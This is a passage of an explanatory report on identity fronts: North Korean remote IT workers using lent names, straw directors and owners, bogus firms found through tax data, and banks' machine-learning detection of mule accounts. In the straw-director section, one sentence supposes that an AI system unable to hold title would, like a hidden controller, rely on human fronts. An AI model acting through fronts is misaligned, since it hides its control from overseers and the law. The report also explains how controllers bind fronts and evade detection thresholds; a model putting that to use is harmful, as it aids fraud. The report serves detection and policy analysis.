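Alexander Travis, a serving soldier, and two Californians, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, went further and let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) says their help got the workers through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The department had said earlier that Travis and Salazar took drug tests on the workers' behalf. A drug test requires someone to turn up in person, but it doesn't expose a remote impostor if the person whose identity he is using takes it for him.

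The court ordered Travis to forfeit $193,265, Salazar $409,876 and Phagnasay $681,926. These sums add up to roughly the total that employers paid, so each is probably the salary earned in that man's name. If so, Travis kept at least 27% of it, Salazar about 1% and Phagnasay about 0.5%, roughly the same share as the British mule who sent £5,000 abroad for £25. Fronts for skilled work can evidently receive as small a share as fronts for bank transfers, though the three men's percentages are minimums.

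Lending and theft can also overlap. Recruiters in Heiner's report often kept copies of the documents people supplied for one account, and could then use them elsewhere without asking. In the Ohio case, one defendant allegedly lent his real name with a fraudulent driving licence.

Better checks against stolen identities may be creating more work for people who willingly lend theirs. The FBI's October 2026 advisory, as Otto describes it, says that better detection has led North Korean workers to pay Americans to appear in interviews and take drug tests. The workers look for people under financial strain. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, adds that the recruiters often claim to be Chinese nationals who need a temporary US presence, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. The practice goes back to at least September 2019, when Travis became involved,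 according to The Record's *US soldier sentenced for helping North Korean IT workers*.

### What exposed the schemes

The Justice Department's announcements about Vong, the Wangs and the three men who lent their names describe what agents found once they were looking, but not what first raised suspicion. An employer sees only one employee with one laptop at a plausible address, while anyone who enters the house can see dozens of laptops belonging to different companies.

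Finding one operation can also lead investigators to another. According to CyberScoop, Didenko sent a computer to Chapman's laptop farm in late 2023, and the authorities seized his website after her arrest in May 2024. A security firm with many clients may notice links that a single employer can't. CrowdStrike, which helped the FBI with its latest searches, reported that workers had reused the same disguised video device across several jobs.

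Organisers have responded by spreading laptops over more homes, so that one raid does less damage, according to Fakti's *FBI*, a summary of the advisory. The search figures fit this account. The Record reported that the FBI found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices at eight sites in October 2024 and about 137 laptops at 21 sites in June 2025. In September 2026 the FBI seized 187 devices from more than 40 homes in Texas. The average per site fell from about nine devices to fewer than five. But three sets of searches are too few to establish a trend, and some of the Texas homes were only suspected laptop farms.

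Detection has not stopped the schemes. Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* reports that CrowdStrike identified an average of two new cases a day in September 2026 and expected the Texas operation to have only a limited effect. In July, the FBI had found a North Korean remote worker at a US federal agency, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*. The FBI has not said how long the worker had been there or what the worker could access.

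### Years of work at a distance

Several of these schemes ran for three years or more, but individual jobs could be much shorter. Vong's aviation contract lasted about four months, and he had at least 13 employers between 2021 and 2024. The overseas workers' arrangements with their American helpers lasted longer. Travis lent his name for about three years, and the arrangement continued when the jobs changed.

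The work was skilled and regularly paid. Fortune describes North Koreans writing and testing code, chatting with colleagues and joining video meetings. Employers kept paying, which suggests that much of the work was acceptable, but some of it did serious harm. A worker in the Wang scheme took export-controlled data from a defence contractor, and the employers in the Knoot case spent more than $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid in wages.

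The controllers never met an employer in person, and paid helpers stood in when a job required someone to be physically present. But one conspirator, Kejia Wang, travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet others involved in the scheme, including a former classmate whom he knew to be North Korean. The Justice Department mentions no such meetings in its accounts of Vong or the three men who lent their names. Remote contact was apparently enough to recruit someone to lend a name, while Wang, who was trusted with a whole network, had personal ties to it.

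Even the person doing the work may not be the controller. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the head of a North Korean delegation in Russia whose job is to monitor the workers and make sure they meet earnings targets, according to *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026). The FBI says that some workers hire freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to complete their assignments for a fraction of the salary. An American company could therefore be paying a front in California for code that a freelancer in Nigeria wrote for a North Korean worker in Russia.

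## Straw directors and straw owners

Kejia and Zhenxing Wang registered companies so that North Korean IT workers would seem to have an American employer. A controller can use a company, unlike a personal account, to invoice customers, hire staff, claim tax refunds, borrow money and own a house. A large payment into a company's account also looks less odd than the same payment into a student's. But a company needs directors and owners whose names go on an official record, and a controller who cannot or would rather not appear there can pay somebody else to be named instead.

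### What the front signs

Suppose a court has banned a man from running British companies, and he pays his neighbour Dawn £300 to be the only director and shareholder of his new cleaning firm. She proves her identity, consents to act as director and is listed as the owner of every share. She then signs the bank's forms, the tax returns, the annual accounts and the confirmation statement, which is filed yearly to confirm that the company's registered details are correct. Or she gives the man her passwords, and he files everything in her name.

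British law requires a company to register its "people with significant control" (PSCs), including anyone who actually exercises significant influence or control over it, whoever holds the shares. The man easily meets that test, but the company reports its own PSCs, and it names Dawn instead of him.

The registry now has a real woman's name, an address and some filings, but no payment records. The bank can see the payments and the devices that log in, and it reaches Dawn when it calls. The tax authority sees turnover, wages and tax claims, so it might question how a cleaning firm earns £2 million without employing any cleaners. None of this information shows that the man tells Dawn what to sign.

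Hiding the owner of a house takes less ongoing work. The straw owner signs the purchase documents once and becomes the registered owner, and the land registry does not record whose money paid for it. The buyer's lawyer and any lender have the best chance of detecting the arrangement, because they ask during the sale where the money came from.

### The front as lawful owner

A mule who runs off with the money usually takes one payment, but Dawn could take the whole business because she legally owns it. As director she can give the bank new instructions, and as sole shareholder she can sell the company. She can also resign, leaving the company with nobody to sign for it, or go to the police. If she dies, her shares pass to her heirs, who may never have heard of the man next door.

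The controller could reduce the risk that a straw director disobeys him by keeping the shares himself, since shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote, but then his name would be on the register. If he puts the shares in a second front's name, he needs two people to obey him. Any controller who can't hold title in his own name depends on fronts, and so would an AI system.

Controllers try to tie the front to them, but none of the usual methods is secure. A side agreement, in which the front acknowledges that she holds the shares for someone else, gives the controller evidence to use in court, but it is also written proof that the public record is false. A power of attorney lets him deal with the bank directly, but she can ordinarily cancel it, and it reveals his existence to everyone he shows it to. Debt gives her a reason to keep cooperating until she has paid it off.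 Threats leave less written evidence, but they also give her a reason to seek police protection. Family ties are probably the most durable, and a house in a wife's or brother's name looks ordinary, though divorce can break the tie with a wife.

Controllers can also leave the front little to steal. Slides by Ekobrottsmyndigheten, Sweden's Economic Crime Authority, describe a typical sequence for companies used in crime: someone buys the company, the board and line of business change, turnover rises unnaturally, and the company is used up within 6 to 12 months. If money leaves the account as fast as it arrives, and the controller abandons the company within a year, the front's legal powers matter much less. But a house's value stays in the front's name for as long as the controller keeps the house.

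### When the arrangement reaches court

Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a person is a shadow director if the company's directors are "accustomed to act" on his instructions. He then owes duties to the company, and if it collapses he can be disqualified as a director and made to pay for some of its losses. Dawn remains liable too, since a director can't escape her duties by leaving every decision to somebody else. It is difficult to prove that the man is a shadow director, because a single instruction isn't enough, and if he gave his orders in person, the main witness is Dawn, who would be admitting her own breach of duty.

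Courts have also decided who owns property when the front and the hidden owner fall out. In *Tinsley v Milligan* (1993), two women had paid for a house together but registered it in one name, which helped them make false benefit claims. When they quarrelled, the registered owner claimed the whole house. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that the other woman kept her share, because she could prove it from her contribution to the price without relying on the fraud. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the Supreme Court replaced that test with a broader one, in which judges weigh public policy and proportionality. A hidden owner can therefore sometimes get his property back, even if he hid it for a dishonest reason. But he has to come forward and explain himself to a judge, and a controller pursued by creditors or police is unlikely to want to.

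### Britain's verified directors

Since 18 November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the UK's company registry, before they act. Existing directors had a year to comply, and people with significant control (PSCs) must verify too. Most people can do it free through the government's One Login service, using an app, by answering security questions or at a Post Office. They receive a personal code, which they attach to each company role they hold.

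Take-up was slow at first. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had verified their identities by the end of June 2026. By 11 November, people had verified 12.18 million appointments, about 86% of those due, and 88.1% of companies had met the requirements, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Appointments are company roles, and one person may hold several (Biometric Update, *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*, 2026). In June, the government counted nearly 4 million verified individuals (*Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*).

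Companies House (2025) expected the check to make it harder to set up companies with fake or stolen identities, to expose disqualified directors, and to link several directorships to one person. An invented director has no passport to show, and a thief now needs much more than a victim's name and address. The registry's guidance says impersonation becomes much more difficult "but not impossible". Linking directorships also affects willing fronts, because someone who sits on fifty boards is easier to spot under one verified identity, so a controller who wants fifty companies may now need more people.

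The same announcement claimed that the registry "will know who is really behind a company", but verifying identities does not establish that. Companies House's *Equality impact assessment for identity verification* describes the result more accurately, as confidence in a person's claimed identity. Dawn would pass, because the check does not test whether she controls the company. The man who gives her orders would not have to take the check, because nobody has registered him.

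None of the one-year figures counts verified directors who turned out to be fronts. ABC Money reports that better detection prevented more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to set up companies, and that the registry took over 138,000 actions against abuse between April and October 2026. These totals aren't broken down by type, so they could include many straw directors or hardly any. A year is also a short time to find them, because a new company can trade for well over a year before its first accounts are due.

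Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) reports the first convictions for breaking the verification rules. On 16 September 2026 a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307. Jill White had taken part in board decisions and signed accounts without verifying her identity. Her fellow director Marc Dillon had verified his, but he let her carry on. Modinat Banjo had signed her company's accounts while unverified. Nothing in the article suggests that any of the three was a front. A straw director who verifies on the first day and then does none of the job does not commit White's offence, which was to act as a director without verifying.

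The UK government has delayed identity verification for people who file documents on a company's behalf until at least November 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* (2026). That check might help against straw directors, since it could show one person filing for dozens of companies with apparently unrelated boards, but it would also flag accountants who file for many clients.

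If stolen names become harder to use, people willing to act as fronts may become more valuable. The FBI says this has happened with North Korean workers. There is no evidence yet from Britain either way.

### Goalkeepers, cat catchers and oranges

Swedes call a straw director a *målvakt*, or goalkeeper, because he takes the shots aimed at somebody else. Swedish company law bans the practice, and the government raised the penalty from January 2025, according to Regeringen's *Ytterligare åtgärder mot att företag används för att begå brott* (2025).

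Swedish agencies have paid particular attention to the market in used companies. Ekobrottsmyndigheten's *Historikbolag som brottsverktyg* (2024) describes the *historikbolag*, or company with a history, which has stopped trading but keeps its tax registrations, bank account and credit standing. The buyer gets an account that a bank opened for someone else's honest business. Slides published by Polisen, the Swedish police, describe companies sold with *målvakter* (straw directors) already on the board. Checks on new companies come too early to catch this, so detection depends largely on what the bank and registry do when the board changes.

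Ekobrottsmyndigheten cites an estimate by a credit-management school that 80% of the historikbolag sold through brokers go to people with criminal intentions. The figure is hard to rely on without knowing how the school could tell what buyers intended, but if it is right, the trade itself is a strong warning sign. The agency's earlier *Fördjupad studie av effekter på den ekonomiska brottsligheten efter avskaffande av revisionsplikten* (2021) reviewed a sample of companies with known målvakter on their boards and found that criminals commonly bought companies that had no auditor. Swedish law has allowed smaller companies to go without one since 2010. Because the agency chose companies it already knew had fronts, the review can show how such companies operate, but not how many there are.

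In *Företag som brottsverktyg*, a presentation for Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention, Hammar lists målvakter (straw directors) among the weaknesses that help criminals use companies, along with self-declared information that is hard to check and a lack of physical inspections. The last two help a straw director, because a false statement about who runs the company may go untested for as long as the company exists.

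The Dutch word for a straw director or owner is *katvanger*, literally "cat catcher". A katvanger may be registered as the director of a company or the keeper of many cars, so that debts, taxes and fines go to someone who can't pay them. Dutch bankruptcy law lets the trustee of a bankrupt company pursue anyone who set the company's policy as if he were a director, much as the British rule on shadow directors does.

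Brazilians call a front a *laranja* (orange), whether the person lends a bank account, a company directorship or a title deed. A straw importer's passport doesn't show where the money for the goods came from. If the importer can't show this either, Brazilian customs law presumes that a hidden buyer is behind the purchase, and the state can confiscate the goods.

### Finding bogus firms in tax returns

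Tax authorities can also find companies with nobody real behind them by looking at what the companies claim to buy and sell. Many of these are bogus firms, or ghost firms, which exist to sell false invoices. Some use a willing front and others use a stolen or dead person's name, but tax data alone can't show which.

*Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) gives a small example of the fraud. Value added tax falls on the difference between a firm's sales and its purchases. A copper supplier with $60 of sales and no purchases owes tax on $60. It claims to have bought $41 of goods from a bogus firm, so it pays tax on only $19. The bogus firm claims $40 of purchases and pays tax on $1. The state loses the tax on $40, and the two firms share the gain.

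Delhi's tax office sent inspectors to suspicious firms and cancelled the registration of those it judged bogus. In *Who is Bogus?*, Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise firms resembling the cancelled ones. The model used each firm's returns and those of its trading partners. The researchers then ranked about 316,000 firms by suspicion, scoring each with a version of the model trained without that firm's label.

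| Place in the ranking | Firms | Known bogus firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 400 | 400 | 305 | 76% |
| 401 to 800 | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| 801 to 1,200 | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 1,201 to 2,500 | 1,300 | 29 | 2% |
| All others | 313,229 | 132 | 0.04% |

The 400 firms that the model ranked highest included 57% of all known bogus firms, an impressive result when only about one firm in 600 was known to be bogus. But the tax office had kept no record of inspections that found a genuine firm. Some of the other 95 firms in the top 400 may therefore be bogus firms that nobody had visited, in which case the true share of bogus firms in that group is higher than 76%. The model may also have learned which firms inspectors preferred to visit, and so could miss kinds of bogus firm that they had never looked for.

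A harder test gave lower figures. The researchers rolled the data back to six past dates, trained the model on what the office knew at each one, and counted how many of the model's top 400 firms the office later cancelled. The share was between 24% and 39% at the first four dates, then 11% and 2% at the last two. It fell because inspectors had had less time to catch bogus firms after those last two dates, so the records contained only 114 and 22 left to find. The model's lists included 40% and 45% of these, slightly more than at the earlier dates. From these simulations, the conference paper *Who's bogus?* (2018) estimated that the model could have recovered $40 million in revenue.

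The Delhi data also suggest that bogus firms adapt. Officials looked for firms that paid very little tax relative to their turnover, and bogus firms tended to have mid-range ratios, which attracted less attention.

Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues later tested a model on real inspections in an Indian state, as reported in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (2024). They sent inspectors to firms that the model had flagged and left a random group uninspected for comparison. The model was accurate in both simulations and the field, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations cancelled or the tax recovered. The researchers attribute this to selection bias and to the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's procedures.

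Figures from India show a similar gap between detecting bogus firms and recovering the money. Authorities there detected 4,153 such firms in the last quarter of 2023, with suspected evasion of about 120 billion rupees, according to TaxTMI. They had recovered about 3 billion rupees and arrested 41 people, roughly one for every hundred firms. The government was piloting biometric checks for firms registering for tax, but a paid front would pass them.

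*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a different approach, which Ecuador tried. The country's tax authority first used audits, tip-offs and tax records to pick out suspicious firms, such as those that reported little or no income while other firms claimed large purchases from them. It tried to reach each one by email and at its registered address, published the names of those it could not find, and let them prove that they existed. About 7% of the candidates dropped out during this process, leaving 811 ghost firms. Nobody independently checked the firms that stayed on the list or those that left it, so the 7% is not an error rate. A straw director could presumably have cleared a ghost firm by answering the tax authority's email.

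Carrillo and colleagues found that 6.5% of ghost firms' invoices were for exact multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of invoices from the same clients' regular suppliers. Many ghost invoices were also for just under $5,000, the amount above which Ecuador requires payment through the financial system. A ghost firm that stays below this threshold can operate without a bank account and so avoid a bank's identity check. The tax authority did not know of these patterns when it drew up its list, so it could use them to find more ghost firms.

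The tax authority then wrote to 1,589 of the companies that had used the ghosts' invoices, told them how much they had wrongly deducted, and gave them ten working days to correct their returns. It pursued these clients rather than the ghosts' owners, who were hard to find and could easily start new firms. The clients had real premises and customers, so they could not disappear as easily as the ghosts. Only about a quarter of the letters led to a correction within 90 days, but those corrections added $20.6 million to the tax the companies reported.

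## How banks detect mule accounts

A bank sees each payment as it happens, whereas a tax authority usually works from returns that firms file long afterwards. The bank can't see why the money moved, so it looks for accounts whose behaviour is hard to explain, ranks them, and passes the most suspicious to an analyst.

### What a mule account looks like

The most characteristic sign of a mule account is money that arrives and quickly leaves. In its 2023 review of payment firms, the FCA described large payments into a new or dormant account, followed by payments out for similar amounts. It also found that some firms mainly monitored outgoing payments. This makes sense for catching stolen money as it leaves a victim's account, but a firm that doesn't also watch incoming payments will probably notice a mule only after the money has gone.

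The FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database* (2025) examined cases from 13 firms. Those that caught mules promptly had relied on unexplained deposits, money that moved on within minutes, transfers abroad and rapid cash withdrawals. In other cases the firm heard of the fraud from an outside source, even though the customer had received deposits close to or above their stated annual income soon after opening the account. The student who lent her account for €200 told the bank to expect about €700 a month, or €8,400 a year, so a single deposit of €9,000 would exceed the annual figure. As in its earlier review, the FCA found that some firms had no income on record to compare deposits with.

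All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Someone who sells a car and pays off a loan the same day produces a large deposit and a matching payment out. Some mules show none of the signs. Linda, who thought her job was translating articles, forwarded payments of £50 to £60, which would hardly stand out in anyone's account.

Banks can also look for links between accounts, such as the shared devices and addresses that the FCA warns about, or shared counterparties. If twenty new customers start paying the same cryptocurrency seller in the same week, that is worth investigating, even though one such customer would be unremarkable. A bank can usually see such links only among its own customers.

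### From alert to decision

*Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Johannessen and Jullum, 2023) describes how banks typically handle alerts. When software raises an alert, someone briefly inspects it to weed out activity easily recognisable as legitimate. The remaining alerts become cases, each of which may combine several alerts and several customers. Experienced investigators then either close the case or report it to the national financial intelligence unit. Anti-money-laundering laws typically don't let software file these reports automatically, so the number of staff limits how many alerts a bank can handle.

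The FCA found that some alerts did not trigger when their conditions were met, and that some analysts did not know why a machine-learning tool had flagged a customer. In its 2025 review, one firm followed a sensible checklist but misread the evidence. Most firms investigated alerts about accounts that received money directly from a fraud victim, but they were less responsive when the money had already passed through another account. This gap is serious because criminals usually cash out between the second and fifth account, according to the FCA's *Firms crack down on money mules but need to do more*. The same publication reports that firms closed the accounts of 238,396 suspected mules in 2025. The regulator is consulting on wider guidance about mules until 24 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Financial Crime Update* (2026).

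### Rules and trees

The simplest detector is a threshold rule, such as an alert for every account that pays more than ten new recipients in a week. Staff can understand a rule and explain it to a regulator. But anyone who guesses the limit can stay below it, just as Ecuador's ghost firms kept many invoices under $5,000. Lowering the limit catches more mules but creates more work for analysts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* that rules usually test one feature at a time. The student might receive a fairly large deposit in a fairly new account and access it from a phone she has not used before. None of these would trigger an alert by itself, though the combination should.

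Tree-based models can learn such combinations. The bank prepares a table with one row per account and columns such as the account's age, the number of recipients and the ratio of money in to money out. A decision tree sorts the accounts by applying a series of tests to the values in these columns. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost use gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects some of the errors left by earlier trees, and the model adds up the trees' outputs to get a score.

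Zhang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC used 280 columns of data. They calculated many of them over the last 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and compared the last week with a longer period to detect sudden changes. New customers are a problem for this approach because they don't have enough history for the comparison. For that reason, the FCA warned firms against relying too heavily on machine learning.

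A table like this describes each account mostly in isolation. The bank can add columns about an account's links to other accounts, such as how many other customers share its address, but it has to decide in advance which links matter.

### Message passing

A graph model starts from the links. Its data consist of nodes, which may be accounts, people or addresses, and edges that connect them. Each node begins with a list of numbers describing it. In each round of *message passing*, a node receives its neighbours' lists, combines them with its own, and ends up with an updated list. Johannessen and Jullum give the general form, which in words is

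new description of *v* = *U*(old description of *v*, sum of *M*(*v*, *u*, link) over all neighbours *u*).

The function *M* determines what each neighbour contributes, which can also depend on the link, such as how much money passed along it. *U* combines the total of these contributions with the node's existing information. The model learns both functions from accounts that investigators have labelled.

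In a much simplified example, each account has one number, the share of incoming money that leaves within a day. A round of message passing replaces it with the average of the account's own number and its neighbours' mean. Two students both start at 0.4. The first shares an address with accounts at 0.9 and 1.0, so her number rises to (0.4 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.675. The second shares an address with two accounts at 0.1, so his falls to 0.25. Their own payments look equally suspicious, but the model now scores them differently. A second round would add information from the neighbours' neighbours.

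### A test on Indian accounts

*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of trees and graphs. It uses five years of retail banking records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, which belongs to India's central bank. After excluding accounts they could not score fairly, Ahmad and Deodhar had 94,063 labelled accounts, of which investigators had confirmed 2,488 (2.6%) as mules.

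One graph model for detecting mule accounts treats every row of a bank's database as a node, with separate node types for accounts, transactions, customers, counterparties, branches, addresses and postal codes. It then runs three rounds of message passing. The first gives each account information about its own transactions and address, the second adds information about counterparties and other accounts at that address, and the third adds information about the wider activity around them.

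A test like this can easily overstate how well a model detects mules if the data include results of the bank's own investigation. For example, a bank may freeze an account after identifying it as a mule, and the model could then use the freeze to flag the account. Ahmad and Deodhar therefore deleted columns such as freeze dates and scored each mule account only on records up to one day before the investigation ended. Genuine accounts have no such date, so their cutoff was one day before the last transaction.

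They kept 14,110 accounts, 373 of them mules, out of training. Three measures describe how a detector did on them:

- **Recall** = mules flagged / all known mules
- **Precision** = mules flagged / all accounts flagged
- **False-alarm rate** = legitimate accounts flagged / all legitimate accounts

The graph model flagged 337 of the 373 mules and 68 of the 13,737 other accounts. It caught 90.3% of the mules (its recall), 83.2% of the 405 accounts it flagged were mules (its precision), and it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other accounts (its false-alarm rate). Accuracy, the share of accounts classified correctly, is not a useful measure here, because a model that never flagged any account would be 97.4% accurate.

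The table includes RelGNN, a more elaborate graph model. Each model produces a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert above a certain threshold. The researchers used a separate set of accounts to choose that threshold, balancing precision against recall.

| Model | Mules caught, of 373 | False alarms | Precision | Mules in first 100 alerts | Mules in first 500 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
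| Graph model | 337 | 68 | 83% | 92 | 340 |
| RelGNN | 295 | 76 | 80% | 96 | 338 |
| XGBoost | 236 | 88 | 73% | 99 | 281 |
| CatBoost | 229 | 98 | 70% | 96 | 281 |
| LightGBM | 222 | 58 | 79% | 98 | 282 |

Ahmad and Deodhar say that their model found 115 more mules than LightGBM, the tree model with the best balance of precision and recall. Their model found 101 more than XGBoost, the tree model that caught the most mules.

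Part of this gap arises because the trees received 58 columns about each account, its holder and its branch, but nothing about other accounts that shared its address or counterparties. Earlier research that Ahmad and Deodhar cite found that trees can match purpose-built graph models when they also get simple summaries of an account's neighbours. The Indian test therefore supports using links between accounts, but it doesn't show that a bank needs a graph model to do so.

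Sampling fewer neighbours from the graph lowered the model's overall ranking score from 0.815 to 0.746, not far above the trees' 0.72 to 0.73. RelGNN ranked accounts better overall, at 0.860, but caught fewer mules at its chosen threshold. That threshold was at the extreme end of its scores, where a small difference between the two sets of accounts made it miss many mules.

Two features of the test may make all five models look more accurate than they are. First, the researchers scored each genuine account just before one of its transactions, whereas a mule's account may have been inactive because the bank restricted it during the investigation. A model could learn to identify mules by that inactivity. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that they chose the date for genuine accounts themselves, and recommend tying it to something other than the account's activity. Second, a bank has to use past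 cases to detect new mules, but the researchers divided the accounts at random instead of by date, so the models could train on mules from the same period, and perhaps the same network, as those in the test.

### Why the trees led in the first hundred alerts

Among the 100 accounts each model scored highest, XGBoost found 99 mules and the graph model found 92. XGBoost did as well as or better than the graph models for about the first 40% of the mules, roughly 150 accounts, but did worse after that.

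The likely explanation is that some mules are obvious from their own payments. An account that receives large sums and is emptied within the hour, week after week, looks suspicious whatever other accounts it is linked to. Tree models are very good at ranking such accounts, and they had a summary of each account's whole visible history, whereas the graph model sampled at most 4,096 of its transactions. The graph model may also have given high scores to some innocent people, such as a mule's flatmate, because of their links, though Ahmad and Deodhar do not examine its mistakes individually.

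Once the obvious cases have been found, the links help identify mules whose own records look fairly normal. Between the 101st and the 500th alert, the graph model found another 248 mules and XGBoost another 182. Which model is better therefore depends on how many accounts the bank can investigate. The difference of seven mules in the first hundred alerts is small, and the researchers trained the graph model only once, so another run could narrow or reverse it.

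### Results from Singapore and Norway

Zhang and colleagues tested LightGBM, a tree model, in real use at the bank OCBC. The model scored between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and analysts could investigate about 100 of them. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% of those from the bank's older rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules must have roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269.

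This is good evidence that the model improved on the rules, because people checked alerts about real customers. But it covers one month at one bank, and the same analysts received the alerts and decided which were correct. They also saw a language model's explanation of why each account looked risky. Zhang and colleagues recognise that such explanations may influence an analyst's judgement, which could have raised the share of alerts they confirmed.

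The 89% is the precision of a short list, like the first hundred alerts in India, and doesn't show how many mules the bank missed. A separate test on past data gave a precision of 91% and a recall of 82%, but it used only cases that somebody had already reviewed. In the labelled data as a whole, 77% of customers were mules, so flagging everybody would have given a precision of 77%. The recall counts only reviewed mules, and most of the customers the model scored each week were never reviewed.

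OCBC's model also gave older customers higher scores, whereas about 70% of the British mule accounts that Experian analysed belonged to people under 40. Mules may differ between the two countries, or the banks may have looked for them among different groups of customers. Either way, a bank can't assume that a model trained elsewhere will work for its own customers.

Johannessen and Jullum used a graph of data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, with about 5 million nodes and nearly 10 million links. The links showed payments as well as who owned a company, ran it or sat on its board. This could in principle help to find straw directors, though the model scored only individuals. Fewer than 0.5% of those individuals were labelled suspicious. The label is much broader than "mule" because it covered anyone who had been the subject of a money-laundering case, including people whose case the bank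 closed without a report.

| Share of suspicious customers found (recall) | Precision of the best graph model overall | Precision of the simplest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 62% |
| 5% | 58% | 36% |
| 10% | 51% | 29% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% |

The simplest model was a logistic regression, which scores each customer by adding up weighted columns of data. Unlike the decision trees in the Indian study, it had columns that summarised each customer's links, so comparing it with the graph model is a fairer test of the graph method. The best graph model clearly outperformed the regression, but some simpler graph models did no better. To catch half of the suspicious customers, even the best model had to flag about ten people for each one it found.

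These results look much worse than the Indian ones, perhaps for three reasons. The Norwegian links recorded only the number and total value of payments over a year, so the model could not distinguish money that left an hour after it arrived from money that left six months later. The broader label probably made the task harder as well, and suspicious customers were much rarer.

### What happens when mules are rare

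A detector's recall and false-alarm rate each describe one group of customers, the mules or everybody else. Precision mixes the two groups, so it also depends on *prevalence*, the share of all accounts examined that are mule accounts. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the prevalence, then

precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a bank with a million accounts has 1,000 mules, and the Indian graph model keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate there. It would catch about 903 mules but also flag 4,945 other customers, or 0.495% of the remaining 999,000. Precision would fall from 83% to 15% because mules make up a smaller share of the accounts.

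| Mules per million accounts | Mules caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,400 (as in the Indian test) | 23,852 | 4,819 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,517 | 4,925 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 903 | 4,945 | 15% |
| 20 | 18 | 4,950 | 0.4% |

The second row uses the upper limit of prevalence in the Norwegian data. At that prevalence, the Indian model would catch 90% of the mules with 48% precision, while the Norwegian model caught half with 10% precision. The rarity of mules therefore explains only part of the difference between the two studies. The last row corresponds to the Brazilian bank in Assumpção, Souza and colleagues' *DELATOR* (2022), where staff had reported about two clients to the authorities for every 100,000 they had not. None of these prevalence figures is the true prevalence of mules, because they count only people a bank has already noticed.

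If 1,000 of a million accounts were mule accounts, the model would raise almost 5,850 alerts. Analysts working at OCBC's pace of 100 alerts a week would need more than a year to review them. Most of the alerts would concern innocent people, who might have their accounts frozen in the meantime.

A bank in this position would raise the threshold and accept a lower recall. XGBoost's lead in the first hundred alerts therefore matters more than it would if 2.6% of accounts were mules. XGBoost's first hundred included one false alarm and the graph model's included eight. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same for a million accounts with 1,000 mules, XGBoost would catch about 265 mules with 73 false alarms, a precision of 78%. The graph model would catch 247 with 582 false alarms, a precision of 30%. The real gap could be much smaller, because one false alarm is too few to estimate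 a rate reliably.

### Mules that nobody has caught

All of these calculations assume that the labels are correct. In the Indian data, a mule is an account that investigators confirmed, and every other labelled account counts as genuine. If a network of mules escaped the investigators, the model learned to treat the network's behaviour as normal. In the held-out test accounts, a mule that investigators missed also counts as genuine, so the model is scored as correct when it fails to flag that account. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge both problems. Their 90% recall therefore applies only to the kind of mule that investigators had already found.

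How much this matters depends on the mules that remain undiscovered. Let *c* be the share of all mules that belong to the kind already found, and *u* the model's recall on the rest. Then

true recall = *c* × 0.90 + (1 − *c*) × *u*.

If half of all mules are of the known kind and a model catches 90% of those, its true recall is 50% if it also catches a tenth of the others, and 45% if it catches none of them. Nobody has measured, for any of these banks, what share of mules are of the known kind or what share of the others the model catches.

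As with the bogus firms in Delhi, some of the 68 false alarms may have been mules, so the true precision may be higher. Johannessen and Jullum suggest that a bank should recheck customers who are labelled regular but have high scores, since its existing checks may have missed some of them. Labels can also be wrong the other way. *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents software for simulating money laundering, notes that investigators may report a customer out of caution, and a model trained on the report then treats an innocent person as a launderer. The software imitates such errors by changing labels at random. Real errors are probably less random, because mules who know how to avoid attention are more likely to be labelled genuine.

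The purpose of the money probably affects detection too. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out that money laundering has no direct victim to report it, so it can go undetected for longer than card fraud. Mules who receive scam proceeds are a partial exception, because the scam's victim may call the bank and identify the account that took the money. Nobody makes that call about a mule who passes on drug money or a front who receives a monthly salary for a job someone else is doing. Banks therefore probably have far more examples of mules who serve fraudsters than of these other kinds.

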